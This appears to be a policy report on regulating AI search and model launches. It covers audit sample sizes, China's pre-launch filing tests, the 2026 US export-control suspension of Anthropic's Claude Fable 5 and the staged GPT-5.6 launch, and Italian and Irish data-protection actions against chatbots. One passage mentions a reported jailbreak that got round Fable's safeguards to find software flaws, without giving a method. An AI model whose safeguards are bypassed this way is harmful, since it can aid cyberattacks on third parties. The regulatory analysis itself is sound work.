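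The version the auditor tests has to be the one the public will get. The auditor would also want the retrieved passages, the instructions the company gives the model, and a record of every answer that a filter blocked or changed. With these, an auditor could tell whether a dangerous answer came from a bad web page or from the model itself, which matters when deciding what the company must fix. Çetin and colleagues point out that companies control AI search at many stages, from the choice of training data to the filters on the finished text, and that they can adjust some of these in a running product.

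The legislator or regulator has to set a pass mark. A single pass mark for the whole product would let thousands of good answers about films offset dangerous ones about medicines. A better rule would set a limit on ordinary errors, a much stricter one on grave errors, and separate limits for sensitive subjects. A company whose feature failed on health could then still launch it for other subjects. The auditor should also record how often the feature declines to answer, since a company can lower its error rate by answering less. That may be good for users, but the regulator should know about it.

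### How many answers are enough?

Suppose an auditor expects about 5% of answers to contain an error and wants to know the true rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The standard formula multiplies the expected error rate by the rate of correct answers, and by the square of 1.96, the multiplier for 95% confidence. It then divides by the square of the margin:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 answers

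A team can grade that many answers in a few weeks. The number is smaller than the EBU and BBC's 2,709, though their answers covered only 30 different questions. The formula assumes that the auditor draws each question independently at random, and repeating a question in another language adds less information than asking a different one.

Detecting rare errors takes a far larger sample. Suppose the law allows a grave error in fewer than one answer in 10,000. If the true rate of grave errors were exactly one in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 answers would have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.9999^30,000). An auditor who grades 30,000 answers and finds no grave errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit.

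| What the auditor wants to show | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|
| An error rate of about 5%, to within one percentage point | 1,825 |
| The same in each of the EU's 24 official languages | 43,800 |
| Grave errors in fewer than 1 in 10,000 answers, with none found | About 30,000 |
| The same limit, with one grave error found | About 47,400 |
| The same limit, with none found by a grader who misses half of them | About 60,000 |

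Failing the product for a single grave error in 30,000 answers would be harsh, because even a product ten times safer than the limit, with one grave error per 100,000 answers, would fail about a quarter of the time. It makes more sense to let the auditor extend the sample after one grave error, under rules agreed beforehand.

An auditor can test far fewer answers if it knows which questions are likely to produce grave errors. If such errors could occur only in 1% of questions, and the auditor could identify those questions, showing an error rate below one in 100 among them would establish an overall rate below one in 10,000. That would take about 300 answers. This is the best argument for concentrating on subjects such as medicine doses and voting rules. But a grave error may turn up in a subject that nobody thought dangerous, so some of the budget should still go to a random sample.

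A service that passes the test could also still do a lot of harm. At 100 million answers a day, one grave error in 10,000 answers means 10,000 grave errors every day. Not every user will act on one, and many would have found bad advice through ordinary links, but the limit may still be too lax for a service of this size. Testing against a limit of one in a million would require grading about three million answers, which is hardly possible before launch.

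### What a 1% release adds

A staged release can provide some of the missing data. If the service in this example opened to 1% of its users, it would produce about a million answers a day, more than 30 times the laboratory sample. At the maximum permitted error rate, about 100 answers a day would contain a grave error, compared with 10,000 at full scale.

Somebody still has to find those 100 errors. Users will report some, but a person who gets a wrong dose often has no reason to suspect it. Nobody can read a million answers a day, so an AI grader would have to pick out suspicious ones for people to check. If it caught half of the grave errors and wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, people would have to read about 1,050 answers a day to find about 50 grave errors. That is feasible for a company like Google, and probably for a well-funded auditor. The company and the regulator should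 agree beforehand on how many confirmed errors would stop the release, since there will be pressure to carry on once the product is in use.

The trial would also test the product with real questions, including odd ones that no auditor would think of. The regulator could keep one group of users on plain search links and compare the groups to measure the benefit to users and the loss of visits to websites.

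Publishers would barely notice a 1% trial, however. If it reduced clicks by 38% among 1% of users, a website would lose less than 0.4% of its visits from that search engine. To see how publishers react, the company could open the feature to everyone in one country with its own language, say Estonia, and compare it with similar countries. Local publishers would feel nearly the full effect. This would be a better experiment but a riskier one, because Estonian readers and newspapers would bear the harm on everyone else's behalf. Even this trial would have to run for many months to show much about jobs or closures.

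The people in a trial deserve some protection too. Unfinished drugs are tested on volunteers who know about the experiment, but a search company can switch on a feature for millions of people who don't know they are testing it. A regulator could require the first stage to be opt-in, although this would make the sample less representative. It could also exclude the most dangerous search topics until the laboratory results are good.

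### Who chooses the auditor and the questions?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a different one after a bad report. The annual audits under the Digital Services Act raise the same concern because the audited service pays for them. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting the fee and assigning the auditor itself. It could also have a second team regrade part of the sample without seeing the first team's marks.

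Critics of AI search have interests too. The broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study compete with AI assistants for an audience. They also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, an instruction few users would give. Oumi sells tools for building AI models and promoted them alongside its results. OpenAI, a competitor of Google, created both SimpleQA and HealthBench. None of this proves that the results are wrong, and Google's preferred alternative to SimpleQA was a question set Google had made itself. It helps that others can check the work. Agnoli and colleagues published their data and complete procedure, and the EBU and BBC set out their grading rules in detail.

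An auditor has to keep some of its questions secret, though, because a company that knows them can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault alone. Google made a narrow fix after a January 2026 investigation by The Guardian found Overviews that gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that the ranges vary with age, sex and ethnicity. Google removed the Overviews for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Slightly reworded queries could still produce them, as IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports. A retest with the original wording would have found nothing wrong. Auditors should publish their method and a few sample questions, and reword or replace the rest each time.

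### When the web or the model changes

An answer can become wrong without any change to the product, for example when a candidate withdraws, a medicine gets a new warning, or somebody fills a web page with false information in the hope that the AI will use it. The EBU and BBC told their journalists to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so the grade describes only that day. The news questions whose answers had the most faults tended to concern fast-moving or complicated stories, and an auditor cannot test answers about news that hasn't happened yet. A partial solution is to test how the system handles change by giving it a copy of the web in which some pages are out of date and others are false.

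Model updates are more disruptive because they can alter every answer at once. The testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Google doesn't necessarily put each new model into Search, but updates could easily make an audit that lasts several months out of date before it ends. The EBU and BBC finished collecting answers on 10 June 2025 and published their results in late October, by which time ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

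A newer model can be better in one respect and worse in another. When AI Overviews moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, their accuracy in Oumi's test rose from 85% to 91%. But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. A regulator that looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed that users had become less able to check what they read.

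A retest can be much quicker than the first audit, because the auditor already has the marking schemes and can put new questions to the old and new versions side by side. Agnoli and colleagues put all 3,611 health questions to Google in three days. Detecting a small decline takes more answers. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise in errors from 5% to 6%, an auditor needs roughly 8,200 answers from each version if the samples are separate, and usually fewer if both versions answer the same questions. With AI graders, this could be done in days, provided that people concentrate on the answers where the two versions differ.

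A 30,000-answer search for grave errors every 12 days is much less realistic. A change plan like the FDA's for medical software could instead require a short retest after each update and limit how many updates a company may make before the next full audit. It could also require the company to keep the last approved version ready to run, so that if a new model started giving dangerous answers, Google could switch back within hours while the auditors worked out why.

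## How have China and the United States controlled AI launches?

Since August 2023, China has required companies to get official clearance before they open a generative AI service to the public, and hundreds of services have passed. US law has no such requirement, but in June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models three days after their release. Two weeks later, it persuaded another company to limit a launch. China relies on a written test that takes months, while the United States acted within days under powers that Congress had not designed for this purpose.

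### Who has to file in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft. The measures cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Research and a company's internal tools are exempt as long as the public cannot use them. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. That wording comes from older internet rules and is vague, but in practice it covers nearly any chatbot open to the public.

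China's filing requirement works as a licence in practice, although Article 17 looks like a duty to notify. The article refers to China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts and give the regulator 30 working days to process complete documents. But the CAC created a separate filing for generative AI that a company must complete before a public launch, and if the regulator doesn't respond, the company has to wait.

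The company applies to the office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in its own province. It submits its security assessment, details of its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service, then pass the case to the national office, which can ask for changes and makes the final decision. The CAC publishes a list of services that have passed.

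An app that only calls a model from an already filed service can register with the provincial office, which is a shorter procedure than filing. It must then display the model's name and filing number. A search company that adds written answers using another provider's filed model can therefore avoid most of the filing work, although search results may make its answers quite different from those the officials tested.

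The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. It therefore cleared well over one service per working day in 2025, so a large country can evidently run checks before launch without stopping its AI industry. The lists do not show how many companies failed, gave up or changed their product to pass.

### The test questions

China's national cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, and the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover all of them. It then draws at least 1,000 of these questions, and people grade the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, both in this sample and in further samples that are checked automatically.

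A second test measures refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that its service should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then tests at least 300 from each set. The service must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a company cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything remotely sensitive. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, on which the government wants the public to get an approved answer.

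A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and a sample this small will usually miss rare but dangerous errors. The company writes the questions itself, so the official tests afterwards are more important.

The Financial Times described those tests in *China deploys censors to create "socialist" AI* (2024). Officials from the CAC's local offices asked the models batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping, and reviewed training data. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. It passed on the second attempt, after a months-long process. The *Interim Measures* set no deadline for this review, so a company cannot safely announce a launch date until the review is finished.

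The standard is less strict about model updates. After an important update, the company must repeat the security assessment itself. This avoids a full official review every few weeks, but it means trusting the company to decide which updates are important and to assess its own work.

### Safety and censorship in the same test

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight come under the heading "core socialist values". These include content that incites people to overthrow the state or harms the country's image, but also terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or health. Five concern commercial wrongs such as the theft of trade secrets, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and physical and mental health. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in services with special safety needs, such as medical information.

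The first two groups of risks take priority, with at least 50 questions required for each risk, or 850 in total. Every other risk needs at least 20, so the two on accuracy and reliability need only 40 together. A general chatbot could pass easily while giving poor answers about medicine doses, one of the main dangers of AI search.

Political censorship is easy to separate from the testing method. A European regulator could keep the fixed question sets, the separate limits for each subject and the cap on unnecessary refusals, and replace the political questions with ones about medicines, voting rules and whether links support the text. Official discretion is harder to remove. A polling date can be checked against a public record, but no record settles whether an answer harms the country's image, so the company has to guess what the official will accept and will probably block more than the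 rule requires.

### Ernie Bot, from announcement to release

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, announced its chatbot Ernie Bot on 7 February 2023, the same day Microsoft presented the new Bing. Baidu planned to build the chatbot into its search engine. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March using recorded demonstrations, and Baidu's shares fell. Baidu then gave access to business customers and people with invitation codes. The CAC published its draft rules on 11 April, while this limited release was under way.

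Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August, 16 days after the rules took effect and 168 days after the presentation. The company reported more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours. Several competitors opened their chatbots to the public at about the same time, so no single company had the whole market after the first approvals.

The regulator was responsible for only part of the 168-day wait, because the product was unfinished in March and the filing system did not exist for most of that period. Still, the wait hurt product quality as well as revenue, since Baidu said a public release would bring it large amounts of user feedback and help it improve the model faster. Journalists who tried the released version found that it changed the subject when they asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. The months of preparation had evidently included political filtering, though outsiders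 cannot tell how much of the time it took.

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It concerns models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified set of tests. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

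An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days cover only the period before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public gets it. A developer that follows the whole procedure could therefore wait much longer than a month to release the model publicly.

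The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance before release, but this limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Two models withdrawn and returned

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a limited group of customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the Commerce Department told the company, in a letter received at 5:21 pm on 12 June, to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate American from foreign users at that scale, so it switched both models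 off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

People in Europe also lost access, without any decision by a European authority. Businesses whose products used the models lost it too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned companies to look for internal tools and customer services that called the models automatically. It described the episode as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

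Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, publicly known software flaws, which it believed other available models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't check its case. Anthropic also said that US officials had taken part in weeks of safety testing before the launch. The government still issued the order three days after the release.

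On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). S&P Global (2026) instead describes the outcome as a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. Access started to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in the department's case. First, the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals of every country. It did not explain which military intelligence uses the models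 made possible.

The other weakness is that giving foreigners access to Fable may not count as an "export". Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company releases the technology itself. Fable users receive answers without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

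The government could reply that access may give away some of the technology after all, because somebody can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train a rival on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay points out that the same rules do not treat handing over a finished program as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. It concludes that the legal backing for the letter was new and uncertain. That seems right, and the department's best argument would justify controls on almost any capable model that foreigners can use online.

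Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House of Representatives committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that this kind of letter, unlike an ordinary export licence, did not need review by several departments. The lack of that review helps explain the speed of the decision, but it also meant that fewer officials had a chance to notice any legal or factual mistake before the models went offline.

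### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said the government had requested this and knew who the partners were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

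Adam Conner, who wrote that article for the left-leaning think tank, argues that the threat of export controls has made a voluntary programme compulsory in practice. In his account, the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Critics on the right reached a similar view earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) includes its author's claim, made when Trump signed the order and repeated after the limited launch of GPT-5.6, that the order was really creating an involuntary system of prior approval.

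It is hard to describe the programme as simply voluntary. The administration can answer that the order creates no duty to seek approval and that no law forbids a company from launching without it, and OpenAI could have refused the request. But S&P Global reports that when a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The programme also differs from an ordinary licence, because a company with a licence usually knows what it had to prove and what it is now allowed to do.

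The US government finished its framework on 1 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. This secrecy favours the large laboratories because the preview largely left out open-source developers, as Stan notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A small developer may have to guess whether its next model is covered.

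Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued on 1 September to make the US government disclose the framework's text and legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon released 132 pages but had blacked out nearly everything of substance, according to Marcus (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). By early November it had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the non-profit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

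Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company might be unable to give a European auditor a test version before launch.

### Speed and legal certainty

| Product | Restricted from | Wider access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie Bot | 16 March 2023, when Baidu began a release by invitation | 31 August 2023 | 168 |
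| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026, by order | 1 July 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, at the government's request | 8 July 2026, when the government cleared a broad launch | 12 |

The American delays were much shorter, but they aren't directly comparable, because Baidu was finishing a new product under rules that were still being written, whereas the American companies had products ready for the public. The United States was also faster at stopping a product, since Anthropic's models went offline on the day of the letter. China has little need for such speed with new services, because officials see them before the public does.

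Companies can be more certain about what they have to prepare in China than in the United States. A company in China can read the list of risks, count its test questions and calculate whether it has reached 90%. It knows less about how an official will judge a political answer or how long the review will take. In the United States, a company outside the framework cannot read the rules, and the tests used to decide whether a model is covered are classified. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a company that works closely with the government can't be sure when a launch is safe from a later order.

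The two governments also look for different dangers. The American tests concern cyberattacks, so a search feature that invented election dates would pass if its model posed no hacking risk. China's tests at least examine the answers that the public will read, which makes them more relevant to AI search, despite the content of their questions.

### Transparency and appeal

China publishes its general requirements and the names of the services that pass, but not the questions officials ask or the reasons for their decisions in individual cases. Keeping the questions secret makes sense, but withholding the reasons is harder to justify, because the Hangzhou company needed to know what to fix.

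In the United States, the order is public but the framework is not. Journalists obtained and published the Commerce Department's letter within four days, companies announced the restrictions themselves, and members of Congress questioned the responsible official in public. These disclosures revealed the government's conduct afterward but did not give Anthropic a published standard to meet beforehand.

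A Chinese company that receives a formal refusal can in principle ask for an administrative review or go to court under general laws. But if officials keep asking for changes, there may be no final decision to challenge. Suing the regulator is a considerable risk because the company will need its approval for the next product. Chinese courts are also not independent of the Communist Party.

American courts are independent, but companies have limited grounds for challenging these controls in them. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the Commerce letter, exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Under its own terms, the June executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The company Legion Legaltech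 sued over the Fable restrictions on 23 June, arguing among other things that the law protects the model's answers as informational material. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with less reason to decide the question. OpenAI had even less to challenge, because it had agreed to a request.

The Commerce Department could act in an afternoon partly because it did not have to hear Anthropic first or explain its evidence. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a company to be heard before an EU institution takes a decision against it, and to receive reasons. A Commission letter like the one of 12 June would therefore be vulnerable in the EU's courts, though the Commission could borrow China's question sets fairly easily.

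## Can data protection authorities stop a chatbot?

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has stopped two chatbots. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy almost at once. In January 2025 it issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, two days after first asking the company for information. A European authority can therefore act about as quickly as the US Commerce Department did. But it has much less freedom to act against a company whose main EU office is in another country, and that now includes OpenAI.

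### Duties before processing starts

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale use of new technology usually meets this test, and a search feature that handles millions of people's questions about their health and money almost certainly does. The assessment must describe and justify the processing and set out its risks and the safeguards. The company writes the assessment itself and normally keeps it in its own files.

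Article 36 adds a waiting period, but only if the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce. The company must then consult its data protection authority. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks in complex cases and pause the deadline while it waits for information. During the consultation it can use any of its ordinary powers, including a ban on the processing. If it doesn't respond in time, the company may go ahead, though the authority can still intervene later.

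Fourteen weeks would be enough to examine a new search feature fairly thoroughly, but the company decides whether it has to consult the data protection authority. If it concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it can launch without telling anyone.

Authorities have tended to discover missing assessments after the launch. OpenAI's first draft of an assessment for ChatGPT was dated 24 February 2023, according to the Garante's later decision to fine the company (*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*). ChatGPT had opened to the public twelve weeks earlier. In July 2026, the Garante fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000 for several breaches, including a late assessment, according to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor (2026). A fine of that size is unlikely to make a large company postpone a launch.

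### Orders to stop

Under Article 58, an authority can demand information, warn a company that planned processing would probably be illegal, or order it to change its practices by a deadline. It can also impose a temporary or permanent limit on processing, up to a complete ban. A company that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

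Formally, a data protection authority bans the processing of data, not the product. But a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user typed, so an order that covers all users' data takes the service offline. An authority can instead forbid only the use of people's posts or conversations for training, which affects future models but leaves the existing chatbot running.

The authority must show a breach of data protection law, or strong signs of one if the order is temporary. It does not have to show that anyone has suffered harm, so these powers are quicker to use than most of the alternatives.

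### The lead authority and the three-month exception

In a cross-border case, the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute. Lawyers call this system the one-stop shop. A company without an EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it on its own territory.

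Many large American technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, have their European headquarters in Dublin (PPC Land, 2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is therefore the lead authority for most AI search in Europe.

Article 66 lets an authority bypass the lead authority and impose temporary measures in exceptional circumstances, when it believes it must act urgently to protect people's rights. The measures apply only in its own country and last three months at most. To get a longer or wider restriction, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks.

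Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU, used this route against Meta's targeted advertising. Its authority ordered a three-month ban in July 2023 and then went to the EDPB. On 27 October, 105 days after the Norwegian order, the EDPB told Ireland to ban the practice across the whole European Economic Area. This is the best available estimate of how long one determined national authority would need to get a practice stopped across Europe against the lead authority's wishes. A case about a new chatbot might take longer, because the legal questions about Meta's advertising had already been argued for years.

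### Italy's ChatGPT order, day by day

In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU, so the Garante could limit processing under its ordinary Article 58 power. It did not need Article 66, and that article's three-month maximum did not apply. The sequence below comes mainly from the Garante's second order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, and its later decision on the fine.

- 20 March: A bug lets some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards.
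- 24 March: OpenAI incorporates a subsidiary in Ireland.
- 30 March: The Garante's president signs an urgent order limiting the processing of Italians' data.
- 1 April: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has by now said that the company will defer to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy.
- 3 April: OpenAI sends an email offering to meet.
- 4 April: The Garante asks how ChatGPT works, what OpenAI tells people about their data, how it keeps out children under 13, and what happened on 20 March.
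- 5 April: The Garante's board and OpenAI's managers hold a video meeting.
- 6 and 7 April: OpenAI writes twice, offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order.
- 8 April: The full board confirms the order.
- 11 April: The board sets nine conditions and agrees to suspend the order once OpenAI meets seven of them.
- 28 April: OpenAI reports that it has met the seven, and ChatGPT returns to Italy.

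The first order rested on four grounds, which Liguori and Foco set out in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). OpenAI had not told people how it used their data. It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data. OpenAI's terms also reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but it did nothing to check users' ages. The bug had prompted the investigation, but all four grounds would have existed on the day ChatGPT launched.

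An unusual Italian procedure made the speed possible. The president could sign the order alone, but it would have lapsed if the board had not confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023). The Garante heard OpenAI after issuing the order, giving it 20 days to respond. This is a workable way to keep the procedure fair, provided that the order is temporary and states its reasons. OpenAI negotiated instead of going to court, so no judge examined whether the case was urgent enough.

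### What OpenAI had to change

OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the seven conditions for ChatGPT's return. It had to publish a notice explaining how it used data for training and link to it in the registration process. It had to let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and let users object to the use of their conversations. It could no longer justify training on users' data by its contract with them, and had to rely on consent or on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own needs against people's rights. It had to provide a way to correct false personal data, or delete it if correction was technically impossible. It also had to ask users their age.

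OpenAI could finish in 17 days because most of this work involved new web pages and forms. The age check relied on whatever date of birth the user entered. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct inaccurate data and offered to delete it instead, which the Garante's conditions allowed. The conditions did not require OpenAI to reduce the number of mistakes ChatGPT made.

OpenAI had more trouble with the remaining two conditions. It had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed in advance. It arranged a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two papers, but the Garante complained that OpenAI had not consulted it. OpenAI also had to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start using it by 30 September. On 29 September it reported that it had chosen Yoti, an outside company that could check identity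 documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie.

The ban gave the Garante leverage. OpenAI met seven conditions before the deadline while ChatGPT was offline, but once the service was back, the two sides argued for months over a publicity campaign. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban led to concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which OpenAI would not have made voluntarily. Economists have since used the four-week ban to measure how losing ChatGPT affected Italian workers and businesses.

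### The €15 million fine

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned, but much more slowly than the emergency order. The Garante opened formal proceedings against OpenAI on 26 January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish DPC recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's EU establishment and became its lead authority. The Garante sent the DPC the file on breaches it considered ongoing, but kept those it considered finished. On 2 November 2024, 19 months after the emergency order, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. It announced the decision on 20 December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the fine the first for generative AI under the GDPR.

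OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, Rome's court of first instance annulled the whole decision (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). It held that the Garante had lost the right to decide, so it did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion. Under that opinion, if a company sets up its main EU establishment while an authority is investigating it, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, because the EDPB had written that the question mainly arose with them. The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". She added that a court should not have to work out whether a breach has ended before deciding which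 authority may investigate it. Other authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects Ireland to take over the case on the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a critique of the judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any connection with the country. If Ireland can't, no other authority can either. The criticism seems fair, because the judge never explained how the Irish authority would acquire that power. Her rule is easy to apply, but it gives a foreign company facing a fine a good reason to open an EU office before the authority decides.

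After ChatGPT launched, data protection authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, and the EDPB set up a task force in April 2023. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, by March 2026 Italy's authority was still the only one to have issued a final decision about the launch period, and the Rome court had just annulled it.

### Could Italy do it again?

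The judgment leaves the emergency power in place, because the judge expressly listed Article 66 among the exceptions to the lead-authority rule. If ChatGPT had a serious data leak, the Garante could still order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, but it would have to show exceptional urgency, and the order would expire within three months unless the EDPB or the Irish authority acted. In 2023 the Garante could set its own conditions and keep the ban in place until OpenAI met them. A company that expects Ireland to be more lenient might now wait for the order to expire.

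In November 2026 the Garante fined Meta, whose EU base is in Ireland, €805 million because the Facebook app had collected photos, videos and related data from about 20 million Italian smartphones without clearly informing people (Kitson, 2026, *Italy slaps Meta with €805m fine*). Scott (2026), in *Italy's €805M Penalty Against Meta Platforms*, argues that other EU regulators could follow the same legal route. That route was probably the ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on information stored on people's devices, which has no lead-authority rule. France has used it for years to fine Google over cookies. It might help against an AI assistant that reads files on a phone, but it would seldom apply to a search engine that only receives a typed question.

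### How Ireland has delayed AI products

Ireland's DPC has never ordered a chatbot offline. It has instead obtained delays by asking questions, by negotiating and, once, by going to court.

Google opened its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in mid-June. The DPC said that Google had told it only that week and had not supplied an impact assessment or a detailed briefing. Google postponed the launch and opened Bard in the EU on 13 July, with more information for users and more control over their data. It also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months. The DPC made no order, and the delay lasted about a month. The process was roughly how prior consultation under Article 36 would work if companies used it, and it succeeded mainly because Google did not want to begin by quarrelling with its lead authority.

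Meta's case took far longer. In June 2024, Meta was about to start training its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The campaign group noyb complained to 11 national authorities and asked them to use the urgency procedure. On 14 June, after talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause. It also held back its Meta AI assistant, saying the product would be second-rate without European data. The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI training, which the EDPB adopted in December. Meta launched a limited version of the assistant in the EU in March 2025 and started training on 27 May, 347 days after the pause began. By then it had improved its notices and objection forms and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output.

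Settling a general legal question took much of that year. In its opinion, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can justify AI training if a company passes a careful balancing test. It also said that an authority may in some cases order a company to delete a model trained on illegally processed data. Deletion would be far more drastic than anything Italy did to ChatGPT, since it could affect every product built on the model. No EU authority has yet tried it against a major chatbot.

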